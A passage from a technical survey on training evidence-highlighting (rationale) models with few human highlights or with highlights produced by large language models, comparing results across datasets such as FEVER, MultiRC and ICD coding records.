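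A system that classifies first can still check its evidence afterwards. In *Making Document-Level Information Extraction Right for the Right Reasons*, Tang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) rank the sentences of a document with an explanation method. They give the classifier the top sentence, then the top two, and so on, until it returns its original label with at least 80 per cent of its original probability. This is the predict-select-verify design that Jacovi and Goldberg proposed.

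For the few texts with marked evidence, Tang and colleagues add one or two losses. The first is −ln of the total attention on the evidence, which is zero when all the attention is on the evidence, however it is divided among the words. They found that this worked better than training the evidence words to have equal attention weights, the kind of target Zhong and colleagues suspected of causing problems with long highlights. The second loss trains the classifier to be as unsure as possible when it sees the text with the evidence removed.

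They report that small amounts of marked evidence substantially improved the extracted sentences without lowering accuracy. One of their datasets has only 327 training reports on brain scans. A keyword-matching program marked the evidence in a tenth of these, and radiology residents marked it in the 86 reports used for evaluation.

### Self-training on a teacher's highlights

Bhat, Sordoni and Mukherjee (2021), in *Self-training with Few-shot Rationalization*, study a harder case, in which labels are scarce too. They keep the labels and highlights of 100 training texts per label and hide both for the rest. Training repeats four steps:

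1. A teacher model learns to predict labels and highlights from the annotated texts.
2. The teacher guesses a label and a highlight for every other text.
3. A student model learns from these guesses, with more weight on the ones the teacher is confident about.
4. The student becomes the new teacher and trains on the annotated texts again, which limits how far it drifts from them.

The teacher's loss is −ln p(y | x) − Σⱼ ln p(rⱼ | x), where rⱼ indicates whether the annotator marked word j. The student's loss is a weighted version of this plus three more terms, which train it to predict the teacher's label from only the words it marks, to make its prediction as uncertain as possible without them, and to mark few words, in unbroken phrases.

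Each cell gives task F1 and then token F1, both in per cent. The middle column gives results for the same model trained on the annotated texts without self-training.

| Dataset | Annotated texts (100 per label) | No self-training | Self-training | Self-training, 25% annotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 200 | 82 / 18 | 86 / 21 | 87 / 31 |
| e-SNLI | 300 | 61 / 5 | 67 / 15 | 87 / 36 |
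| FEVER | 200 | 70 / 15 | 74 / 51 | 89 / 39 |
| BoolQ | 200 | 56 / 16 | 61 / 18 | 62 / 51 |
| Evidence Inference | 300 | 41 / 30 | 43 / 19 | 46 / 9 |

Self-training raised the task score on all five datasets, by 2 to 6 points, but its effect on agreement with human highlights was inconsistent. On FEVER, agreement rose from 15 to 51, then fell to 39 with more than a hundred times as many annotated texts. On Evidence Inference, self-training lowered agreement, and extra annotation lowered it further. The paper's table doesn't report variation between runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

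The student also trains on the teacher's mistakes, a known weakness of the method that could contribute. After about ten rounds, the highlights began to drift on most datasets. The extra terms also need careful balancing. In a smaller test on film reviews, a student trained to predict from the marked words, with no pressure to keep them short, marked nearly everything, giving 93 per cent recall and 22 per cent precision.

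The predictor reads the full text at test time, so these models have no select-then-predict guarantee either. Bhat and colleagues see access to the full text as an advantage, because a bad highlight is then less likely to cause a wrong label.

### Borrowing a signal from another task

Checking a claim against a document resembles natural language inference (NLI), the task behind e-SNLI. *Plausible Extractive Rationalization through Semi-Supervised Entailment Signal* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) uses a model already trained on NLI to produce highlights for a selector.

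1. They take the 10 per cent of training texts that have highlights and convert each sentence to an NLI label. A highlighted sentence becomes "entailment" if the document supports the claim and "contradiction" if it refutes it. Every other sentence becomes "neutral".
2. They train the NLI model further on these sentences, each paired with its claim.
3. The NLI model then judges each sentence in the training data. A sentence counts as highlighted if its NLI label matches the text's true label.
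4. The selector learns to reproduce these artificial highlights, and the predictor learns to output the label from the selected sentences.

One FEVER claim is that *Kung Fu Panda* made more than $1 million on its opening day. A sentence giving the opening-day takings as $20.3 million entails the claim, and the true label is "supports", so the sentence becomes a highlight. If the true label had been "refutes", the sentence would have been excluded because it entails the claim. The artificial highlights therefore depend on the true label, as many human ones do.

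The predictor receives only the selected text, so this method keeps the select-then-predict design. The table gives agreement as sentence F1, which counts matching sentences instead of matching tokens.

| Dataset | No highlights (information bottleneck) | 10% highlights, with NLI | All highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 38.9 | 80.1 | 83.4 |
| MultiRC | 23.1 | 56.4 | 64.1 |
| BoolQ | 10.3 | 29.6 | 76.0 |

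On FEVER, training on a tenth of the highlights gave almost the same agreement as training on all of them, and the model was slightly more accurate than one that read the full text (93.7 against 93.0 per cent). The method is poorly suited to BoolQ because the highlights there can run to six sentences in a row, and some of those sentences look irrelevant when the NLI model evaluates them one at a time. The selector picked only a fifth as many sentences as people did.

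Both the NLI training and the highlights helped. On MultiRC, starting from a language model with no NLI training lowered sentence F1 from 56.4 to 52.6. Keeping the NLI training but leaving out the highlights was far worse, cutting agreement by 58.9 per cent. Adding more highlights hardly helped, with sentence F1 at 57.9 when 25 per cent of the texts were highlighted and 58.0 when 50 per cent were.

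Yeo and colleagues also tried to fool the selectors by putting a misleading sentence in front of each document. For a claim that Earl Scruggs played the banjo, the added sentence says that someone else played the mandolin. On FEVER, the selector trained on all the human highlights picked the added sentence 54.6 per cent of the time, and the one trained with NLI picked it 32.3 per cent. On MultiRC the rates were almost equal, at 68.3 and 67.2 per cent.

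### Using what annotators left unmarked

Yue and colleagues try to get more from each highlight by also learning from the words outside it. They first train a selector on labels alone and run it on the highlighted texts. Wherever it picks three or more words in a row that the annotator did not mark, they call the phrase a shortcut. One example, from a negative film review, is "received a lukewarm response on review sites". Training then adds a loss for each shortcut z:

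L(shortcut) = KL(uniform ‖ q(y | z))

With two labels, the loss is zero if the predictor gives each label a probability of 0.5 when it sees only the shortcut, and the loss is 0.51 if it gives one label a probability of 0.9. A second version of the method learns to imitate the vectors of known shortcuts, so it can apply a similar penalty to texts without highlights.

The method assumes that unhighlighted text is not evidence. This is doubtful for the film reviews, where the original highlights are not exhaustive, so many of the supposed shortcuts could be good reasons for the label.

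With highlights on a quarter of the texts, the shortcut losses raised token F1 by about 1 to 6 points over plain training on the same highlights. The plain versions are more useful for judging the effect of annotation, because Yue and colleagues trained them with highlights on none, a quarter and all of the texts.

| Dataset | Highlighted texts at 25% | Token F1: none | Token F1: 25% | Token F1: all |
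|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | about 6,000 | 23.9 | 55.4 | 59.4 |
| BoolQ | about 1,600 | 19.7 | 43.0 | 51.3 |
| FEVER | about 24,500 | 25.4 | 40.7 | 68.9 |
| Movie Reviews | 400 | 28.1 | 30.4 | 38.2 |
| Evidence Inference | about 2,000 | 8.9 | 25.1 | 16.5 |

Training with a quarter of the highlights produced 89 per cent of the total gain on MultiRC, 74 per cent on BoolQ, 35 per cent on FEVER and 23 per cent on film reviews. On Evidence Inference, agreement was higher with a quarter of the highlights than with all of them. The fully supervised version has no target for the length of the selection, which may matter on this dataset because evidence is so rare. It also lets the predictor read the full text, so the two versions differ in more than the number of highlights.

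Yue and colleagues report that agreement on MultiRC peaked when 15 per cent of the texts were highlighted, and conclude that more highlights may not be better. But they seem to have tested a version that also trains on altered copies of the highlighted texts, with other words replacing the shortcuts. With 25 per cent highlighted, adding these copies lowered token F1 on MultiRC from 56.2 to as low as 40.3, so the copies, rather than the extra highlights, may have caused the decline past 15 per cent.

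In *REFER*, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini ask whether a few highlights also help with unfamiliar texts. Yue and colleagues provide some evidence that highlights do help. They trained models on the ERASER film reviews and tested them on SST-2, whose reviews are much shorter. Without highlights, the task F1 was 45.3 and varied widely between runs. With 400 highlighted reviews, it was 75.9, and with the shortcut losses as well, it was 79.4 to 79.9. Some of this gain may come from also training the predictor on the full text of the highlighted reviews.

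### Which results can be compared

The table lists the main results, with approximate counts where a paper gives only a percentage. The rows for Yue and colleagues are for the version that imitates shortcuts, without altered copies.

| Source | Dataset | Highlighted training texts | Share | Unit selected | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paranjape and colleagues | FEVER | 24,500 | 25% | sentences | token F1 63.9 |
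| | MultiRC | 6,000 | 25% | sentences | token F1 54.0 |
| | Movie Reviews | 400 | 25% | sentences | token F1 28.2 |
| Yue and colleagues | FEVER | 24,500 | 25% | words | token F1 47.0 |
| | MultiRC | 6,000 | 25% | words | token F1 57.0 |
| | Movie Reviews | 400 | 25% | words | token F1 34.6 |
| Bhat and colleagues | FEVER | 200 | 0.2% | words | token F1 51 |
| | Movie Reviews | 200 | 12.5% | words | token F1 21 |
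| Pruthi and colleagues | IMDb and highlighted reviews | 1,200 | under 5% | words | token F1 46.3 |
| | propaganda | 540 | 5% | words | token F1 41.2 |
| Yeo and colleagues | FEVER | 9,800 | 10% | sentences | sentence F1 80.1 |
| | MultiRC | 2,400 | 10% | sentences | sentence F1 56.4 |
| Chan and colleagues | SST | – | 0.5% | words | AUPRC about 0.75 |

Token F1 scores on the same ERASER dataset are roughly comparable, although Bhat and colleagues also hid most of the labels. Sentence F1 and AUPRC need separate comparisons. The safest comparisons are between models that a single team trained and scored in the same way.

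The classify-then-extract method's score on the film reviews depends heavily on the setting. It was 46.3 in the original paper and 32.2 when Yue and colleagues ran the method on ERASER's version of the reviews. Their run used a third as many highlights and far fewer labels, and ERASER's test reviews have exhaustive highlights.

There is also reason to be cautious about the FEVER score of 63.9. When Yeo and colleagues reran that model with a quarter of the highlights, its sentence F1 was 38.4, slightly below the 38.9 it reached with none. The change from tokens to sentences probably doesn't explain the lower score, because their rerun on MultiRC scored 52.7, close to the original 54.0. The gain on MultiRC therefore seems reliable, while the gain on FEVER may depend on training details.

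### What a percentage leaves out

The number of highlighted texts a method needs is a better guide than the percentage for someone planning a new dataset, because "only 10 per cent" could be cheap or unaffordable depending on the size of the dataset. ERASER's training sets range from 1,600 film reviews to 549,309 sentence pairs in e-SNLI, so a quarter of the highlights means 400 reviews or about 137,000 pairs. Bhat and colleagues used 100 texts per label, which is 12.5 per cent of the film reviews but 0.05 per cent of e-SNLI.

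The effort per text varies too. An e-SNLI highlight is about two words long, while exhaustively highlighting a quarter of Evidence Inference would take about 1,000 hours. At two or three minutes per claim, annotating a quarter of FEVER's training set would take up to 1,200 hours, but that includes judging the claims. When annotators must find the evidence to decide on a label, marking it as they go probably adds little time. Highlighting only a small share of the texts saves the most time when the labels already exist.

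The counts also exclude highlights used for validation. Pruthi and colleagues set aside 300 highlighted reviews for development, three times the number at which their method overtakes supervised attention. Bhat and colleagues recommend stopping self-training when the loss on validation highlights starts to rise. FEVER's validation set has about 6,100 texts, compared with 200 for training. Someone with only 200 highlights would have to take the validation set from those, and would probably get lower agreement than these results suggest.

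## Language-model highlights in place of human ones

Even methods that learn from few highlights need hundreds of them, and more for validation. A large language model can highlight evidence in thousands of texts for a small fraction of what annotators cost, so researchers have begun to train smaller models on its highlights. The result depends on how closely those highlights match the ones people would have made, and on which mistakes the smaller model copies.

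### From a prompt to a training set

The procedure usually has five steps:

1. Prompt a language model to label a text and quote the words that support the label.
2. Find each quotation in the text and turn it into a row of ones and zeros.
3. Compare the results with human highlights on a small set of texts, and revise the prompt.
4. Run the final prompt on the remaining texts, and discard those for which the model gave the wrong label.
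5. Train the selector on what remains, with the same loss as for human highlights.

For the invented film review, the model might answer "positive" and quote "superb acting" and "rescues the ending", which gives the mask (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Matching fails if the model quotes "superb performance", which is not in the review, and is ambiguous if the model quotes only "the", which occurs twice. Such failures can be rare. *From Documents to Spans* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that about 99 per cent of the passages its model quoted from medical records occurred there word for word. In most of the others, the model had corrected spelling or expanded abbreviations.

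Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe the first four steps in detail in *LIME-LLM*. Their method explains a classifier's predictions by having a language model replace words while keeping the text fluent, whereas LIME deletes them. To develop the prompts, the team needed highlights for SST-2 and for CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable English, but neither dataset had any.

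They first had four language models label and highlight posts from HateXplain, and compared the models' highlights with the human ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, but they don't report its score, and the main text names a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the annotator. They then collected 30 human-highlighted examples for each of the other two datasets and used them to refine the instructions, choosing the best of seven prompts.

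| Dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training texts kept | Agreement between two people on test texts (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 5,971 | 0.84 |
| CoLA | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 2,426 | 0.64 |

On SST-2, the model marked about a third more words than people did, since its recall was 1.33 times its precision. Grammatical errors are usually confined to one place, which may be why the model found them more reliably. Choosing the best of seven prompts by its score biases that score somewhat upward.

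Mihaila and colleagues kept only the texts the model labelled correctly, and removed incoherent or scattered highlights after a light manual check. The cost of the model limited them to about 6,000 training texts from SST-2. They used the highlights to tune prompts, not to train a selector.

The agreement figures in the last column need some caution. According to the main text, two people labelled the test sentences independently, but according to the appendix, they verified the language model's highlights. If both started from the same highlights, the agreement of 0.84 partly measures how often they accepted the model's suggestions.

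### How well language models mark spans

Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, compared six language models with human annotators on three tasks: marking errors in short texts generated from data (such as weather forecasts), errors in translations, and propaganda techniques in news articles. They prompted the models to give the exact words, a category and a reason for each mark.

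Propaganda detection is the most like marking evidence for a label. The annotator has only the article, and a phrase that stirs up fear is the reason for saying the article appeals to fear. Checking a forecast against weather data is more like fact verification, because the marked words conflict with the data. Marking translation errors is the least similar, since the marks don't support any label for the text as a whole.

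The table shows the model with the highest F1 on each task. The first F1 counts an overlap only if the category also matches, while the second ignores categories. The second is the better guide to highlighting, where one label usually applies to the whole text.

| Task | Texts | Best model | F1, same category | F1, any category | Marks per text: people / model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts from data | 1,200 | o3-mini | 0.33 | 0.46 | 2.5 / 1.5 |
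| Translations | 2,854 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.7 / 1.4 |
| Propaganda | 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.14 | 0.34 | 14.2 / 18.5 |

Kasner and colleagues call this moderate agreement. On the texts generated from data, these three models mostly matched or exceeded the average agreement between pairs of crowd workers who had passed a qualification test. On propaganda, the models fell well short of people. The best model scored 0.20 on gamma, a chance-corrected measure that compares the position and category of marks, while expert annotators scored 0.31 with each other before reconciling their differences.

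Low agreement does not always mean that the model was wrong. Kasner and colleagues checked 216 of the models' marks by hand and judged 49.5 per cent fully correct. By the same method, they judged 45 per cent of 108 human marks correct. The models' correct marks overlapped with the human ones on only 51 per cent of characters, even when categories did not have to match, so many of them were good marks that the human annotator had not made.

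As with human annotators, instructions made a large difference. Removing the detailed guidelines lowered Llama 3.3's F1 from 0.20 to 0.11 on a development set, and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.25 to 0.20. Adding five worked examples raised Llama 3.3's score to 0.25 but lowered DeepSeek-R1's to 0.21, so a prompt that suits one model may not suit another.

Highlighting a thousand texts cost about $500 with crowd workers and $3.60 with o3-mini. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025. Stronger ones would probably misread fewer texts, but people would still disagree about how much to mark.

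### Testing whether a model may replace an annotator

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for deciding whether to hire human annotators, a question that an F1 of 0.46 does not settle. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining annotators about as well as that person does. None of the paper's ten datasets contains highlights, but the test accepts any measure of similarity, so token F1 can be used.

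In the invented post "You people are complete idiots", annotator A marked "complete idiots", B marked "idiots", and C marked "people" and "complete idiots". Suppose a language model marks "complete idiots".

| Person left out | Model's average F1 with the other two | That person's average F1 with the other two | Closer to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.73 | 0.73 | tie |
| B | 0.90 | 0.58 | model |
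| C | 0.83 | 0.65 | model |

The researcher repeats this for every post. For each person, ρ(model) is the share of posts on which the model did at least as well as the person, and ρ(person) is the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. The model beats that person if the data give significant evidence that

ρ(model) > ρ(person) − ε

The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the model is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the alternative is an expert, 0.15 for a skilled annotator and 0.1 for a crowd worker. To test the inequality, score each post 1 if the person did better, 0 for a tie and −1 if the model did better. With n posts, an average score of d and a standard deviation of s, the test statistic is

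t = (d − ε) / (s/√n)

Here are invented results for 100 posts with ε = 0.1:

| Person left out | Model better / tie / person better | ρ(model) | ρ(person) | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 / 40 / 30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −1.28 | 0.10 |
| B | 50 / 30 / 20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | −5.10 | below 0.001 |
| C | 40 / 35 / 25 | 0.75 | 0.60 | −3.14 | 0.001 |

The model beats annotators B and C, even after a correction for running three tests at once. It does exactly as well as annotator A, but 100 posts are too few to rule out that it is worse by more than 0.1. The model passes overall because it beats at least half of the annotators.

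In the experiments by Calderon and colleagues, at least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets with some form of prompting. The results depend heavily on ε, however. When they varied it for four models, nearly all passed on nearly every dataset with ε above 0.3, and nearly all failed with ε below 0.05. A model that passes is therefore good enough given a stated allowance, but may still be slightly worse than the person it replaces.

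The test also favours a model that marks what most people mark. For tasks with fixed categories, Calderon and colleagues prove that always giving the majority answer earns a perfect score. *Disagreeing Rationales* treats a minority's highlight in hate speech as potentially reasonable, but a model could pass the test without ever marking "people" in posts like this one. Calderon and colleagues describe a variant that gives minority opinions more weight.

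They recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 texts, or up to 300 highlights with three annotators. Bhat and colleagues trained a model on 200 highlighted film reviews, so checking a language model can take as much annotation as training on a few human highlights. The highlights used for the check can later serve as test data for the selector, as long as nobody used them to choose the prompt.

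### Medical models trained on model-made evidence

Hospitals assign standard codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) to patients' records, mainly for billing and statistics. A record can be thousands of words long and have a dozen or more codes, so human highlights are scarce and expensive. In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) had medical professionals highlight the evidence in 150 records. They then compared these highlights with ones from Gemini 2 Flash, which received one record and one of its codes at a time.

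Gemini's token F1 was 30.1 per cent, or 37.3 per cent if a matching word could come from anywhere in the record. The attention weights of PLM-ICD, a classifier trained only on codes, scored 4.3 and 8.8 per cent. By these measures, Gemini matched the experts' highlights much better than unsupervised attention did, but it was far from reproducing them.

Li and colleagues trained two kinds of smaller model on Gemini's highlights: PLM-ICD with an added loss on its attention weights, and a tagger that assigns a code, or no code, to each stretch of text. The table compares the text each model selected with the experts' highlights. For PLM-ICD, the selected text is the 50 words with the most attention. Span F1 requires an exact match with a whole highlighted span. The two comparisons use different data, and all figures are percentages.

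| Comparison | Model | Code F1, micro / macro | Token F1 | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attention loss | PLM-ICD, codes only | 73.4 / 68.2 | 9.5 | 2.7 |
| | PLM-ICD, with Gemini's highlights | 73.3 / 67.9 | 10.6 | 3.9 |
| tagger | PLM-ICD, codes only | 68.2 / 61.1 | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| | tagger trained on Gemini's highlights | 67.8 / 53.5 | 21.8 | 26.5 |
| | Gemini itself | – | 29.4 | 18.2 |

The attention loss barely changed accuracy or agreement. The tagger agreed with the experts much more closely, though its macro F1, which weights rare and common codes equally, was 7.6 points lower than PLM-ICD's. Part of its advantage in agreement comes from the length of the selections. The experts marked roughly 13 words per code, so a 50-word selection could reach a token F1 of only about 0.4 even if it included every word they marked.

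The tagger outscored Gemini, the model it had learned from, on whole spans. Li and colleagues explain that Gemini sometimes missed a phrase in one record that it had marked in others, while the tagger learned the general pattern and marked the phrase consistently. The tagger still scored well below Gemini on individual words.

Adding human-highlighted examples from five records to Gemini's prompt raised the looser token F1 of its own highlights from 32.2 to 66.4 per cent for high blood pressure and from 37.4 to 44.8 for type 2 diabetes. Training a tagger on the improved highlights raised its score from 75.3 to 86.2 for high blood pressure but lowered it from 62.4 to 60.2 for diabetes.

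Zhang and colleagues report larger gains in accuracy. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a record with its codes and asked for a passage supporting each code. They then trained the smaller Llama 3 8B to write the evidence before each code. The table gives the micro F1 for codes in per cent.

| Training data | Outpatient records | Hospital records | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 records with codes | 47.9 | 47.0 | 252 hours |
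| the same, with model-made evidence | 53.6 | 55.7 | 264 hours |
| 200,000 short passages and 248 records with evidence | 67.3 | 57.2 | 22 hours |

The first two rows are the most direct test because they use the same records and the same small model. Adding evidence raised F1 by 5.7 and 8.7 points and increased training time by 5 per cent. However, the evidence came from a model almost nine times larger, so the small model may have gained medical knowledge from it as well as learning which parts of the records to use. The small model also wrote more text before each answer, which can help in itself.

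The third method trains mostly on short passages paired with codes. Some passages were extracted from records, and Llama generated others for rare codes. The training data includes 248 records, with evidence marked by people in the hospital records and by a language model in the outpatient ones. Adding the passages to these records also improved agreement with human-marked evidence, raising the hit rate for an IOU above 0.5 from 47.0 to 54.2 per cent.

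Each of these models can use the whole record when it assigns a code, so none is a strict select-then-predict model. Neither study trains the same model on human highlights for the same records. Li and colleagues say their 150 highlighted records are too few for that.

HateXplain would suit this comparison because thousands of its posts already have human highlights. Researchers could train one selector on those highlights, a second on a language model's highlights for the same posts, and a third on labels alone, then test all three on held-out human highlights. A second version of the experiment should spend the same amount on human and model highlights. At the prices Kasner and colleagues paid, the money for 1,000 human-annotated texts would pay for about 139,000 annotated by o3-mini.

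### What the wrong-label filter removes

If a language model labels a positive review negative, its highlight probably marks evidence for the wrong side. Discarding such cases is sensible, but it changes the mix of reviews. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reviews are ironic, and the model labels 95 per cent of the plain reviews correctly but only half of the ironic ones. Discarding the mislabelled reviews leaves 855 plain ones and 50 ironic ones, so the ironic share falls from 10 to 5.5 per cent, and the selector trains on fewer of the reviews where evidence is hardest to find.

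A correct label does not guarantee a good highlight either. With two labels, a model that guesses is right half the time, so some of the 50 ironic reviews may have passed by luck. Mihaila and colleagues added a manual check for this reason, but they removed only highlights that looked incoherent or scattered. A neat highlight of the wrong phrase could still pass.

The filter also depends on the existing labels being correct. Where a label is wrong, the filter discards the text if the language model labelled it correctly and keeps it if the model made the same mistake. It also keeps few texts when the model is unreliable. In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) tested 17 older models on hate speech in Bangla and found F1 scores below 45 per cent even for some large ones. Small changes in the prompt also changed the labels, so which texts the filter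 kept would depend partly on the prompt's wording.

Putting the correct label in the prompt avoids discarding anything, but the model may then try to justify a label that the text doesn't support. This can happen in medical coding because hospital staff assign some codes from notes that are missing from the record. Zhang and colleagues therefore let Llama answer "No Evidence Found". A model given the label can also reveal it through the words it marks, as can people who highlight a text after learning its label. Filtering reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the model still chooses a label before marking the words.

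### Shared errors and circular scores

When several people highlight a dataset, their habits differ and some of their errors cancel out, whereas a single language model applies the same habits to every text. The taggers trained by Li and colleagues could learn to mark phrases that Gemini occasionally missed, because Gemini had marked those phrases elsewhere in the training data, but they could not have learned to mark a kind of evidence that Gemini always left out.

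Kasner and colleagues found several such habits. When marking propaganda, Llama 3.3 highlighted spans averaging 92 characters, while people's averaged 40. Llama 3.3 marked no errors in 6 per cent of the translations, while people marked none in 66 per cent. A selector trained on such marks would probably learn to select too much. A single person's habits can also affect a whole dataset, since one person did the highlighting for nearly all the ERASER film reviews, but a single language model can highlight far more data.

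Using several language models may help if they make different mistakes. *xList-Hate* (2026) cites research in which language models often disagreed markedly about the same posts. It also notes that human biases depend on an annotator's background and group membership, while the biases of language models come from their training data and the aims of the companies' alignment training. Two models with similar training could therefore give the same wrong answer.

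If the same language model highlights both the training and test data, the test can't detect errors that the two sets share. For example, if the model always leaves out words such as "hardly", a selector that learns to omit "hardly" from the invented review "The acting is hardly superb" would not be penalized for it.

| Selection | Token F1 with the language model's "superb" | Token F1 with a person's "hardly superb" |
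|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| "hardly superb" | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The selector that copied the error gets a perfect score when tested against the language model's highlights, and the better selector looks worse. More test data from the same source would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

Circularity can also enter through quality control. Zhang and colleagues had a language model assess each passage and replace those that failed until every passage passed. The share of passages judged to support their codes rose from 66.5 to 100 per cent, but the procedure could only end at 100 per cent. Their human check is better evidence. People agreed with the model on 96.8 per cent of 4,645 final passages, and since the model had accepted them all, people seem to have rejected about 3 per cent.

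*LIME-LLM*'s evaluation may also be circular. One Claude model made the highlights used to tune its prompts, another generates its explanations, and the SST-2 test highlights may have started as Claude's suggestions. If this favoured Claude, replacing it with another company's model should lower the score, which is the chance that a highlighted word ranks above an unhighlighted one. The score fell from 0.681 to 0.578 with GPT-4.1, but was 0.682 with Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini also did better than Claude on HateXplain, where people made the highlights, so there is little sign that the test favoured Claude.

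### Three claims about one highlight

A highlight from a language model could be right in three separate ways. It could match what people would mark, show why the language model chose its label, or show how the smaller model trained on it makes predictions. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, makes a similar distinction for models of human decisions. A system that first predicts a choice and then adds a plausible reason can be accurate and convincing without identifying the cause of the choice. Wang argues that evidence for an explanation has to rule out such a system.

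| Claim | What to test | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It matches what people would mark | the highlight | overlap with highlights that people made without seeing the model's, or the alternative annotator test |
| It reports why the language model chose its label | the language model | whether its label changes when the marked words change, compared with other words |
| It describes the smaller model | the smaller model | the same test on the smaller model, after training |

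Suppose a language model labels "A horror movie that lacks cohesion" negative and marks "lacks cohesion" as the evidence. People would mark the same words, but the model may not have relied on them. It could have relied on "horror", or the review and its rating could have been in its training data. To test this, a researcher could replace "lacks cohesion" with "has real cohesion" and ask for the label again in a fresh prompt. If the label is still negative, the marked words were not decisive.

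The second claim does not apply when the prompt includes the label, as in both medical studies, because the language model made no choice for its highlights to explain. *LIME-LLM* prompted the language model for a label first and then for the words that justified it. Those words may be the real reason for the label or a justification produced afterwards, and agreement with human highlights cannot show which.

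The third claim is about a classifier trained after the language model marked the text. A classifier trained with "lacks cohesion" as a highlight may learn to mark those words but still base its prediction on "horror". *xList-Hate* makes a related point about classifiers trained on a language model's written reasons, which is that the additional training weakens any causal link between the reasons and the predictions. Li and colleagues ran deletion tests on three classifiers trained only on codes, but judged the models trained on Gemini's highlights by accuracy and agreement with experts. Those results show that the tagger finds better evidence for a reader, but not whether its codes depend on that evidence.

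Even a strict select-then-predict model needs a test in which researchers change unselected words, whether people or a language model made its training highlights.
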